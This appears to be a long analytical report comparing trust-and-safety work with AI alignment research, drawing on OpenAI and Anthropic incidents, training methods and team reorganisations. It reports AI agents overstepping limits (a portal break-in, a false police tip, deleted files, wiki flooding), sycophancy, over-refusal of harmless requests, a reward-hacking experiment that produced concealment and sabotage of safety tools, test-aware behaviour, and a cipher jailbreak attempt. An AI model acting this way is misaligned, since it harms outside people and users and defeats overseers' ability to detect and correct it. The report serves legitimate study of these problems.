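Alignment research saves more people in expectation than the 900 saved by the work on suicide only if the chance of extinction is at least moderately high and the research reduces it noticeably. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, research has to cut it by about 0.11% to save as many people. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, research could eliminate it and still save fewer.

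Nobody can measure the chance of extinction, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Christiano's estimate of a 10–20% chance of irreversible catastrophe, spread over 50 years, comes to at least 0.2% a year, twice the figure in the top row. Someone who thinks the whole scenario is confused would choose a figure below the bottom row. With 8 billion lives at stake, a small change in the estimate can reverse the ranking, so the result depends mostly on what a person already believed.

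The effect of alignment research is just as uncertain. OpenAI could in principle introduce a better way of answering suicidal users in some places before others and compare the results. But a team studying deception in future models could publish excellent papers for ten years without learning whether its work had made extinction less likely. The work might even have made extinction more likely, if companies used it to release powerful systems sooner.

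The sum also counts only deaths, so it leaves out the many users who are in distress but survive. It leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, too, and counting them would make the figure for alignment far larger. A company deciding how to spend its next million dollars needs to know what that money would change. It might decide that five more reviewers are worth more than an eleventh alignment researcher, even if it considers extinction the bigger danger.

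Formal definitions of catastrophe can partly determine in advance which dangers rank higher. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a risk is systemic if a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a trade-press summary. An explosion that killed 51 people would exceed that threshold, but the 900 deaths in the example would fall far short of it because they would happen one at a time, in separate conversations.

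### Rare users who could kill many people

Biological weapons and large cyberattacks don't fit the division between the groups, because the harm could be catastrophic but a user would cause it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It also sets out how OpenAI detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents.

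Stopping a would-be poisoner involves much of the same daily work as stopping a fraudster. A classifier flags a conversation, someone reads the account's history, and the company closes the account or calls the police. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against people who might use the model to develop weapons of mass destruction, although it had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that release reports both tests of how the model responds to violations of the usage policy and a long assessment of its alignment.

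A company that overlooks a romance scammer this month may catch him next month, after he has robbed several more people, but it may not get a second chance to stop someone who is growing a pathogen. It therefore makes sense to flag biology questions on much weaker suspicion, though this will also flag many students and vaccine researchers. The company then needs reviewers who know enough about biology to recognise an innocent question and enough about abuse to recognise a cover story. Neither trust-and-safety staff nor alignment researchers are likely to include many such people.

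### From distressed users to training

Concern about emotional dependence on chatbots moved in the opposite direction, from individual users to how companies train models. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It therefore did not see how many users were having disturbing conversations, in which the chatbot might offer to help them talk to spirits or plan a suicide.

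OpenAI had some warning from a study of heavy users that it ran with a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The troubling results appeared online that March. MIT Media Lab's copy of the same article, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, recounts that the study gave safety researchers the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had suffered.

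In April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI linked this behaviour to mental health and emotional over-reliance, and looked for the cause in how it trained and reviewed updates. No user had broken a rule, so investigators looking for abusers would not have found the problem. A later risk report from Anthropic excluded flattery because it isn't sabotage. A company that looked only for abusers and sabotage could therefore miss a problem like this one.

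By October 2025, OpenAI was treating users' emotional dependence on a model much as it treated other faults in a model. Its staff wrote a detailed guide to what unhealthy attachment looks like and how the model should respond, had outside clinicians review it, trained the model further and measured the result. The company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Andrea Vallone, then at OpenAI, was among those working on how models should respond to distressed users.

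OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 1.2 billion users, that is 1.8 million and 840,000 people, with some overlap. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, automated graders found that the new model behaved as intended 97% of the time, against 50% for its predecessor. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired answers. OpenAI reported that a 2026 update, which gave the model a summary of relevant safety concerns, improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by a further 39%. These improvements were measured in the model's responses and don't show whether users were better off.

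This work needs someone who knows what a dangerous conversation looks like and someone who can change a model without damaging its other behaviour. The guide to unhealthy attachment is recognisably a content policy, although OpenAI applies it to the model's side of the conversation.

### Misalignment as casework

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which their models had caused trouble for people outside the company. Most involved agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts one case, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such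 behaviour. The company had signed a European Union code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category.

OpenAI published six more reports in September and began a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In October it published another four. It rated two of these as critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Customers have also lost data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental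 organisation, attributes the losses to misalignment in how the model interpreted users' instructions and permissions. An AI system wrote the entry's reasoning. A business that lost its database would take the same problem to customer support.

In the best-documented case, on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible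 for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. Security analysts confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to reveal the breach.

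A smaller case at Anthropic had a more obvious human side. On 18 July, the company had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. Police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which the department reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

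Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and related cases as having minimal real-world impact. Some of the cases involved government websites, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company withheld the names of the organisations concerned, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Trust-and-safety staff make similar decisions about whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

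Alignment researchers have also started to search records the way investigators do. After Anthropic learned that its models had entered outsiders' computer systems during security tests, its staff scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which a copy of Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. Anthropic notified everyone affected. A trust-and-safety team looking for fraud would work in much the same way, using a broad filter and then a closer review to narrow the records to a handful of confirmed cases.

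The delays of 83 and 81 days suggest that alignment teams could use some of trust and safety's practices, such as keeping staff on call and maintaining contacts in government. But most of the first 54 days of the Medicare case passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, and better contacts would not have shortened that time. OpenAI's security team was also the one that wrote to Australia. These cases show that misalignment now produces victims and deadlines, but a company could reasonably give the casework to its security department and leave the trust-and-safety and alignment teams where they are.

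### Failures that leave no incident

Some people accept that agents now cause ordinary trouble but still think the main danger is of a different kind. Every disclosed case left a trace that someone eventually found, but a system that hides its aims would behave well until it could achieve them, so there would be no earlier incidents to count.

The cases give this reply some support. Anthropic found that in its four security incidents Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. It kept to the exercise it had been given, and in some cases it tried to stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the following month, examines tests run by a British government institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That rate is alarming, but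 it also makes the behaviour easy to find. An investigator could become very good at catching careless agents without learning how to catch a deceptive one.

People don't always notice the faults that affect them. OpenAI had AI systems read millions of conversations for signs of misalignment, and the systems found some that users had apparently missed. A careful reader could still have found those faults in the transcripts, but if a model is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, its transcripts may contain nothing wrong.

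Researchers therefore try to produce deception under controlled conditions. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model was trained on real programming tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Anthropic has also collected case studies of agents that altered records or hid changes to code, to serve as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once developers have seen an agent hide a change, they can test other models for the same behaviour.

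Researchers can also repeat an event with one fact changed, which a fraud investigator cannot do with a suspect. Anthropic edited the transcript of one security incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This weakens the innocent explanation that it believed the exercise was fictional.

Trust-and-safety staff might answer that they have always dealt with people who hide. Someone who grooms children keeps the conversation friendly for months, and a competent fraudster opens accounts that look normal. Many of these people are never caught, so trust-and-safety teams also don't know how many cases they miss. But fraud victims eventually notice the missing money, and the team can study those cases and catch other fraudsters by the same signs. If a model capable of taking over deceived people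 successfully even once, nobody might be in a position to study it afterwards. How much this matters depends on whether weaker models will try the same thing first and fail, which a reader would also need to know to choose a row in the extinction table.

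## Whether the same skills serve both kinds of work

People who guard against different dangers may still need many of the same skills. Willner argued in his March 2024 talk at Harvard that moderators and people who train AI models share one task, classification, and that humans are bad at it.

### Sorting and values

Willner separated the values behind a moderation rule from the work of deciding which posts break it. The public argues mostly about values, because everyone has them, but he thought poor classification did more damage. In Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), an edited text of the talk, Willner gives the example of Facebook's trouble over breastfeeding photos around 2009. He said that whether to allow them wasn't a very interesting question, and that the hard part was getting a moderation system to tell them apart from other nudity every time. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation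 to India, the rules required moderators to remove anything else that was sexually explicit, and they began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

His most striking evidence was the 40% agreement among twelve Facebook employees deciding whether to report suspected child abuse material. Willner didn't explain how he measured agreement, but he probably meant that all twelve gave the same answer for 40% of the images. He can't have meant the average agreement between pairs of employees, because with two options even a six-to-six split on every image would leave 30 of the 66 pairs, or 45%, in agreement. If all twelve agreed on 40% of the images and their mistakes were independent, each employee could have given the usual answer about 93% of the time, since 0.93 to the twelfth power is about 0.42. That is much better than "40%" suggests, but a reviewer with a 7% error rate would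 still make 70 mistakes in a day of a thousand decisions.

Engineers train older moderation software to predict what a human moderator would decide, so it copies the moderators' inconsistency. Willner said RLHF has the same fault, because people select the examples of good answers that the model learns to imitate. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he recalled, it refused to give facts about sharks because the company had taught it that violence was bad. (Two sentences later he was talking about bears, so he may have misremembered the animal.)

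A model can become this cautious even when people label every example correctly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model that refused every harmless request in the test set after training on human ratings. The annotators knew the policy well and had been labelling similar material for months. But only a third of the harmless requests in the data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added a badly rated refusal to each harmless request, and the next model no longer refused everything. Solving the problem took someone who understood how a model generalises from an unbalanced set of examples, since a more consistent moderator wouldn't have prevented it.

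### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

Following one rule helps show which skills each stage requires. Mu and colleagues published a sample policy under which a model must not give instructions to someone who asks how to harm themselves. It should decline with an apology that acknowledges the person's emotional state. The model may still discuss suicide rates or write a story in which a character dies by suicide. The policy doesn't reproduce OpenAI's real rules, but OpenAI's researchers have described three ways to put a rule like this into practice.

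One method is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, built one for OpenAI with a self-harm category that covered graphic descriptions of self-harm and expressions of support for it. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so finding 1,000 examples at random would have meant reading about 2.5 million prompts. They first had the language model GPT-3 write examples from templates with random details, such as a teenager's forum post about a friend. They then ran an early version of the classifier on real prompts, with personal information masked, and chose prompts to label: some at random, some that looked like violations and some that the classifier was least sure about. For rare categories, this method found up to 22 times as many violations as random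 sampling.

Outside annotators labelled the samples from written instructions. OpenAI's auditors met them regularly to discuss borderline cases and disagreements, and OpenAI rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. For each category, the auditors checked ten samples that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier rated as likely violations. Checking random labels would not have been enough, because an annotator who missed every case of self-harm would still be right about nearly all the prompts. Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has managed a moderation team, but choosing what to label next and training the classifier are machine-learning work.

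The finished classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs in the self-harm category. It doesn't write replies, so the part of the rule about acknowledging someone's feelings needs another method.

Rule-based rewards are a method for training the chatbot's own replies. Mu and colleagues assumed that "relevant stakeholders" had already agreed on a policy, and said that designing one was outside the scope of their work. They broke the policy into short true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains an apology or criticises the user. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand, including 118 to requests that called for a gentle refusal, and used them to find the grader's mistakes and reword its instructions over repeated rounds. The largest grader was right about 94% of the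 time, and the smallest about 44%.

The grader's probabilities then become part of the reward that the chatbot receives in training:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained only on helpfulness ratings. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. Software adjusts the weights until the total reward correctly ranks four artificial replies to each request, ranging from ideal to forbidden.

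Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 2.0 to a thorough answer that includes a method of self-harm and 1.2 to a kind refusal. A grader then estimates the probability that each reply acknowledges the person's feelings, which has a weight of +1, and the probability that it contains forbidden content, which has a weight of −3. If those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.95 for the harmful answer, its total is 2.0 + 0.10 − 2.85 = −0.75. If they are 0.90 and 0.02 for the refusal, its total is 1.2 + 0.90 − 0.06 = 2.04. Over many replies in training, the chatbot gradually shifts towards the kind that scores higher.

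Mu and colleagues also had researchers rate replies without knowing which model had written them. The model trained on human safety ratings produced no forbidden content but refused 15% of harmless requests. The one trained with rule-based rewards refused only 3% but gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time. Choosing between them is a policy decision. The comparison provides little evidence about the self-harm rule, because its requests called for either full help or a flat refusal. In a separate automated test, the researchers found that their standard settings produced poor gentle refusals, and they improved these refusals by training on more requests that called for them.

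The third method, deliberative alignment, trains the model on the policy text itself. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), researchers start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it a request together with the relevant part of the policy. The model reasons about the policy in writing before it answers. The researchers then delete the policy from the record, and a reward model with access to the policy filters out poor results. They train the chatbot on what is left, so it learns to recall the policy without being given it. In a final round of training, the same reward model scores new answers, so nobody has to label replies by hand at either stage.

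Deliberative alignment makes a policy writer's choice of words more important, since a vague sentence about self-harm could carry over into the model's reasoning. Outsiders have had little chance to study this effect. According to *STAR-1* (2025), earlier studies of deliberative alignment had provided no concrete policies, so its researchers wrote their own for eight categories of harm, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

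| Method | Who writes the rule | Who turns it into behaviour | If the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | OpenAI staff, who revise the instructions after meeting annotators | Annotators label examples, auditors check them and researchers train the classifier | People may have to relabel the examples before researchers retrain |
| Rule-based rewards | "Relevant stakeholders" | Researchers write true-or-false statements, tune the grader and train the chatbot | Researchers edit the statements and train the chatbot again |
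| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI staff, whose departments the company doesn't name | Researchers have models generate and filter examples, then train the chatbot | Researchers generate new examples and train the chatbot again |

Anthropic calls the written principles it uses in training a constitution. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) reports that the January 2026 version moved away from a simple list of rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states in its preface that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. Its two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, trained as philosophers. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers named in the acknowledgements were Catholic clergymen.

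Writing such a document takes skills that a moderator or machine-learning engineer may not have. Anthropic has policy specialists for more detailed questions about self-harm. Ryn Linthicum, its head of user well-being policy, has a master's degree in clinical psychology and previously led a mental health policy team at TikTok, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's conference biography, *Ryn Linthicum*.

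### What companies use now

OpenAI uses several of these methods together. It reported in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that its main reasoning models learn safety policies through deliberative alignment, and that it also checks conversations separately. For self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner then compares it with the written policy. Staff can edit that policy without retraining a classifier. In some 2025 launches, this kind of checking used as much as 16% of total computing power.

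Labelled examples are still useful. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the public version of its policy-reading model. It is less clear whether OpenAI still uses rule-based rewards as it described them in 2024, although the reward model in deliberative alignment serves a similar purpose.

Anthropic uses a suicide and self-harm classifier to scan conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website. When it flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. ThroughLine, a company that specialises in online crisis support, maintains the list of services.

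These systems still make mistakes. In October 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on about 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model followed the company's rules in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version, according to heise's *ChatGPT*, a report on a German technology news site. It therefore broke the rules in about 90 conversations. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

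Models that can apply a written policy have also changed how people write policies. Willner compared the old way of drafting to astrology, because writers had to guess how moderators would interpret their words and retraining was too slow for them to find out. With GPT-4, a writer could change a sentence and see at once which decisions changed. Willner and a couple of engineers got the model to agree with his decisions more than 90% of the time within a week or two. The researchers who tuned the grader for rule-based rewards worked in much the same way. Both jobs required people to write instructions that a stranger could apply consistently, and to patiently read the mistakes and work out which sentence had caused them. This is probably the largest overlap in skills between trust and safety and alignment research.

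Agreement with Willner measures consistency, so a model that copied his mistakes would also score well. In OpenAI's own 2023 comparison, GPT-4 matched lightly trained people but did worse than experienced, well-trained moderators, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* Models have improved a great deal since then. Willner also now has a commercial interest in the subject, because he founded Zentropi, which makes AI tools for labelling content. Techdirt's podcast on online speech, *Ctrl-Alt-Speech*, introduces him as Zentropi's founder.

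### What each skill leaves out

Suppose two models answer all 1,000 of the difficult self-harm conversations perfectly. One has learned the rule, while the other has learned to follow it only when a conversation looks like a test. A policy specialist who read the answers would give both models full marks, however much experience she had with suicidal users.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the document that defines how its models should behave, acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It also acknowledges that deliberative alignment is not a complete solution. Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but a model that has learned to cite the policy might cite it regardless of its actual reason for the answer.

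To tell the two models apart, alignment researchers could remove the signs of a test and see whether the answers change, or look for differences inside the models. They could also build a model with a known hidden aim and check whether their methods find it. Trust-and-safety staff could help make the test conversations realistic, which matters a lot if a model behaves well only when it notices that a test is artificial. But people learn little about designing the rest of the experiment from a career in moderation.

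A researcher can know how to train a model without knowing what rule it should follow. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would have been useless to people in other countries. Rule-based rewards could have trained a model to give that number reliably. Someone who had worked on suicide prevention internationally would probably have noticed the mistake before training began.

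Other choices are harder, such as how to handle fiction about suicide. OpenAI's sample policy allows stories about suicide, while Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios centred on it. A company could do both by letting its model write the story and showing the banner. Whether it should depends on how such stories affect vulnerable readers and how often people use fiction to disguise requests about themselves. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when users signalled self-harm but couldn't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to send a teenager to someone else. Better training might make Claude's choices more consistent, but someone would first have to decide which choice is right in each situation.

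OpenAI draws on many kinds of expertise to write its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. Dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone in the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the rules for users under 18. The company also argues that even a highly intelligent model couldn't work out the rules for itself, because intelligence doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

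Willner expects arguments about values to grow as classification improves. While moderation is erratic, a company can blame a bad decision on poor enforcement. Once a model applies the self-harm policy almost exactly as written, people who dislike the result will blame the policy. If he is right, better research will increase the demand for people who can write and defend rules.

People also look for ways around any rule, and the two skills complement each other in countering them. OpenAI published an example in which a user asked how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The user disguised the question with a simple letter-substitution code and told the model, o1, not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the question in its reasoning, identified the trick and refused. Training can therefore defeat some disguises without a separate rule for each. But people who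 want forbidden help will try something else, and an investigator who has watched them do so can better predict what they will try. She might expect someone to exploit the exception for fiction by asking for a story in which a character explains a method in detail. A researcher could then test whether the model reveals the method.

### People who crossed

Steven Adler is the clearest example of someone who moved from content policy to work on catastrophic risk. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast interview, he recalls that OpenAI had no content policy when he joined in December 2020 to manage product safety. He helped decide which uses of its models to allow, how to detect violations and what to do about them. One of his first projects was to adjust the thresholds of an inaccurate content filter. He worked on its replacement and on OpenAI's moderation service,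 and co-wrote the 2022 classifier study. He then led early work on deploying GPT-4 before moving to the governance team, where he and a colleague evaluated models for dangerous capabilities. His last research there was on AI agents and on preparing for artificial general intelligence.

Markov, who built moderation tools for ChatGPT, was the first author of the classifier study. According to the Integrity Institute, he studied symbolic systems, a Stanford degree that combines computing with philosophy, linguistics and psychology. He has both sets of skills, but there is no sign that he changed fields to get them.

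Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and was head of safety systems from 2024 until he left in 2026. His work covered model alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The title of analyst doesn't show how much of his early work was trust and safety, so his work may have changed less than his promotion suggests.

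Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and led the company's research on distressed users in her last year there. In January 2026 she moved to Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her move suggests that Leike considers knowledge of how models should treat vulnerable people useful for alignment. But she was already leading research, and she and Heidecke had both co-authored the studies on rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment. An investigator who had never trained a model would find the same move harder.

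Willner went further, though he did not become an alignment researcher. His first job at Facebook, in 2008, was helping users reset their passwords, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dave Willner*. By the time of his Harvard talk, he was helping to train small language models to apply content policies. Someone who starts in frontline work can evidently learn to work closely with AI models, though Willner did so some 16 years into his career.

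These careers show that people can move between the two kinds of work or combine them, but not how often such moves succeed. Podcasts and news sites report on people who reached senior posts and are unlikely to mention an analyst whose application to a research team failed. Senior staff may also succeed in a new field because they manage people well or because executives trust them, rather than because they are skilled at classification or research.

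All four people who crossed worked at OpenAI, where changing roles may have been unusually easy. Adler remembers about 180 employees when he joined, of whom about 30 worked on products. In a company that small, whoever was available might write the policy, adjust the filter and test the next model. A large company with separate career ladders offers fewer such chances, even if the work requires the same abilities. None of the four went from theoretical alignment research to investigating child abuse or fraud, so their careers are almost no evidence of whether skills transfer in that direction.

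A company could test this more directly by giving investigators, policy writers and alignment researchers the same three tasks. Each person would rewrite an ambiguous self-harm rule so that strangers apply it consistently, find out why a model has started refusing harmless questions, and design a test to detect a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Investigators and policy writers would probably do better at rewriting the rule, and researchers at designing the test. It is harder to predict who would do better at explaining the refusals, since the cause could be either a badly worded instruction or an unbalanced set of examples.

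## What followed when companies joined or split their safety teams

OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff so often since 2023 that its history offers a rough test of whether the groups do better together or apart. A proper test would take two similar companies with the same structure, change the structure at one, and then compare their enforcement, research and staff turnover. OpenAI is only one company, and much else changed there at the same time. Adler remembers about 180 employees in December 2020, while The Information counted roughly 4,500 in July 2026. A company that grows 25-fold needs new teams and managers regardless of its views on alignment and content policy.

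### Trust and safety loses its head

Willner ran trust and safety at OpenAI until July 2023, so the people who wrote the usage rules and the people who enforced them presumably had the same boss. When he left, chief technology officer Mira Murati took over the team until the company could find a successor, according to The Verge. OpenAI said it wanted "a technically-skilled lead" to design and build systems for safe use, which sounds more like an engineer than a former moderator such as Willner.

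OpenAI announced Superalignment in the same month. Alignment research gained a named team, two well-known leaders and a public budget, while trust and safety got a temporary manager who already had another job. Willner described leaving as his own decision, and companies often take months to fill a senior post, so the timing doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI ranked alignment research above trust and safety.

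By December OpenAI had stopped trying to fill its trust and safety vacancy. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short news item, relays a report that the company was replacing the team with three others. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of models.

OpenAI probably moved most of trust and safety's work to Safety Systems and listed two other teams beside it, so "split" is a misleading word for the change. One of those other teams, Superalignment, was already five months old and would have had little work for a fraud investigator. This account of where the work went is a guess, because none of the three teams' descriptions mentions user reports, investigations or bans.

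In 2026, Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who chaired the board's safety committee, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a report on the testimony, lists the safety groups he named: safety systems (which worked on guardrails and evaluations), preparedness, alignment, model policy (which develops the Model Spec), and other teams that focused on investigations. So by then the people who wrote rules for the models and the people who investigated abuse were in different teams. OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that enforcement was even more spread out, with some of it in the Support organisation.

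Two hundred people would be about 4% of OpenAI's staff. It isn't clear whether Kolter counted the support analysts, and he probably left out reviewers who work for contractors.

The tasks of trust and safety continued, but apparently no department still combined rule-writing and enforcement under one head. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators still weren't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. It isn't clear that the lack of a single head was to blame. An executive with a social media background might have demanded such a search, but social networks with large trust-and-safety departments also overlooked serious harms for years. Vallone, who later took up the problem, came from Model Policy, one of the scattered teams.

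### Superalignment, apart and then absorbed

OpenAI's Superalignment team came close to the separation that some alignment researchers want. It had its own leaders, a promise of resources and no content policy to write, and it lasted ten months. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research efforts, according to Fortune (2024). The dissolution can't have caused the resignations that preceded it, though the two leaders may have expected it.

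Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The Information reported a more charitable view from several AI safety experts, who said that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic" with other AI researchers. This supports putting alignment researchers close to the people who build models, but has no direct bearing on whether they should sit with moderators.

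The article also noted that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power, and that a new committee to advise the board on safety consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board. OpenAI corrected part of this in September 2024, when Kolter became the committee's chair and Altman was no longer a member.

Computing power is the only resource with a published figure. Tech Brew relays a New Yorker report that Superalignment received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. If that percentage and the promised 20% refer to the same total, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had announced. The totals may differ, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Even so, 2% would meet the promise only if the total had since grown at least tenfold.

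OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of processors even though it had no fraud queue and no usage policy to enforce. This weakens the argument that a separate team protects alignment research from dilution. Superalignment was presumably competing with the teams that trained and ran OpenAI's products, which would want the same processors under any reporting line. Testing the merger would require knowing whether the researchers got more or fewer processors after they joined the larger research group, and nobody outside OpenAI knows that.

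Staff turnover looks worse for OpenAI, but the cause is harder to identify. Fortune (2024) reported in August an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. By then Kokotajlo was a public critic who had called the race to build such systems reckless. Some people may have left because OpenAI broke up the team, while others may have lost confidence earlier or had a better offer. John Schulman, who led alignment work after Leike, went to Anthropic that August. Having a rival founded by former colleagues makes leaving much easier.

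Fortune added that these researchers' work had also improved controls on existing products. If so, trust and safety lost that help when the researchers left, even though the two groups were on separate teams.

### Teams that ended with their leaders

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reports that other departments absorbed the team and that Brundage gave constraints on publishing as one reason for leaving. As with Superalignment, a senior person left and the team closed soon afterwards. This suggests that both teams depended heavily on their leaders' standing inside the company, and a separate team has little independence if the company closes it whenever its leader resigns.

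The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 was a much smaller event than it sounded. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes a spokesperson who called the reorganisation routine for a fast-moving company. The spokesperson said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere in the company but couldn't say exactly where.

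Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment at most in name, although The Next Web describes it as the successor. Altman created it in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, whereas Superalignment was meant to do technical research with a large computing budget. Kolter's list from later in 2026 still includes an alignment team that helps to train models. The end of Mission Alignment was probably a change of name and seven transfers, which would be about 3.5% of the 200 safety staff, rather than another closure of alignment research.

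In March 2026 Altman also gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. For safety staff who wanted the chief executive's attention, this may have mattered more than the end of Mission Alignment.

### Safety under the head of alignment

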